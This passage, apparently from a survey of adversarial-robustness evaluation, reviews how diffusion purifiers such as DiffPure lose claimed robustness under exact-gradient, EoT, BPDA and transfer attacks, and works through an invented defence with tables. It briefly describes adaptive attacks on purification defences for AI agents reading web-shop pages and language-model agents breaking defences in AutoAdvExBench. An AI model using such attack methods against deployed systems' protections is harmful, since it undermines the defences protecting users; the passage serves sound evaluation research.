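This is the only large gain over a static model in the table, although that model had no robustness. Croce and colleagues also used only ten attack steps, so a longer attack might have lowered the figure further.

### Evaluations from 2025 and 2026

Newer evaluations have mostly confirmed these findings, and DiffPure is the best-documented case. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) traces how its measured robustness fell as testers improved their gradients and controlled the randomness. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in all the earlier programs that were meant to compute exact gradients, including mismatched time steps. The table gives results on CIFAR-10:

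| Test of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original test, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Exact gradients, averaged over 50 runs (Du and colleagues) | 42.75% |
| Exact gradients, majority vote over ten runs (Kassis and colleagues) | 39.45% |
| Exact gradients, correct in all ten runs (Kassis and colleagues) | 17.19% |
| Randomness controlled (reported in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*) | 16.8% |

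The tests used different classifiers and image samples, but much of the spread in results comes from how errors were counted. Under a majority vote, purification still gives an ordinary classifier some robustness, though far less than that of the best adversarially trained models. Kassis and colleagues then allowed smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by visual similarity instead of the usual perturbation budget. Accuracy fell to about 3%, even with a majority vote over 128 runs.

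Researchers still disagree about the best way to attack random purifiers. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over all random draws weakens an attack, and they target the vulnerable draws instead. Kassis and colleagues repeated that attack with corrected gradients and found almost no benefit on DiffPure. On another purifier, the attack left 25.39% robust accuracy under a majority vote, compared with 16.8% for the standard attack.

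Wesego and Rooshenas are more optimistic about purifiers that optimise the image directly instead of running a fixed denoising process. They attacked their own defence using second derivatives and EoT, and report higher robust accuracy than earlier purifiers under L-infinity attacks, though the defence was weaker against L2 attacks. Their result is the best recent reason not to rule out such defences, but outside researchers have broken many defences that had passed their designers' own adaptive attacks.

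Testing remains uneven. *NADD* (2026) still evaluates a diffusion purifier with approximate gradients, and *FPT-Noise* (2025) assumes that attackers do not know about its defence for CLIP. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) limits its claims to transfer attacks and describes attackers who know the defence as an open challenge. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) shows how much that knowledge can matter. On web-shop pages processed by AI agents, an adaptive attack cut accuracy from 40.0% to 8.3% when the defence was JPEG compression, and from 39.6% to 12.1% when it was added noise.

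Automation may make thorough tests more common. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that no automated tool could fully evaluate a defence. In Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues' *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), language-model agents broke 37% of real research defences and 87% of simpler ones written as exercises. Models have since improved, so current agents can probably break more.

### A worked judgement on an invented defence

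Suppose a new purifier takes 20 gradient steps from a random starting point and makes an adversarially trained classifier 45 times slower. Its designers report that robust accuracy under AutoAttack rises from 60% to 74%. A tester runs the full procedure on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255:

| Test | Static model | Defended model |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 88.0% | 87.4% |
| AutoAttack, run directly on each model | 60.0% | 74.0% |
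| Transfer, with clean images in place of failed attacks | – | 65.5% |
| Transfer, with failed attacks kept | – | 62.5% |
| Square | 66.2% | 75.1% |
| RayS, with the random start fixed | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| PGD with exact gradients, one random draw | 61.5% | 70.3% |
| BPDA, one random draw | – | 65.2% |
| BPDA with EoT, 20 random draws | – | 61.1% |
| Attack designed for this purifier | – | 59.0% |
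| Correct under every attack | 60.0% | 58.2% |

The transfer attack alone removes most of the claimed gain, as long as the tester keeps the failed attempts. Square, which uses the model's scores, does much worse against the defended model than the undefended one. RayS, which uses only the predicted labels, does almost equally well against both, so the purifier is probably distorting the scores. RayS also beats PGD with exact gradients, although PGD has far more information, probably because the gradients shrink over the 20 steps. The better result with BPDA supports this explanation. Averaging over random draws removes another four points.

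In the last row, the defended model is correct on 18 fewer images than the static one. Suppose 31 images are robust only with the defence and 49 only without it. If the defence made no difference, chance would typically produce a gap of about √80, or nine images. A gap of 18 is therefore weak evidence that the defence does harm, but strong evidence against a 14-point gain. The defender should keep the static model, which is at least as robust in these tests and 45 times faster.

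If the final figure had been 66%, and had barely changed when the tester doubled the attack steps and random draws, the purifier would have shown a provisional gain of six points. The defender would still need to compare the purifier with a larger, static adversarially trained model that has the same running time, since that model might gain more.
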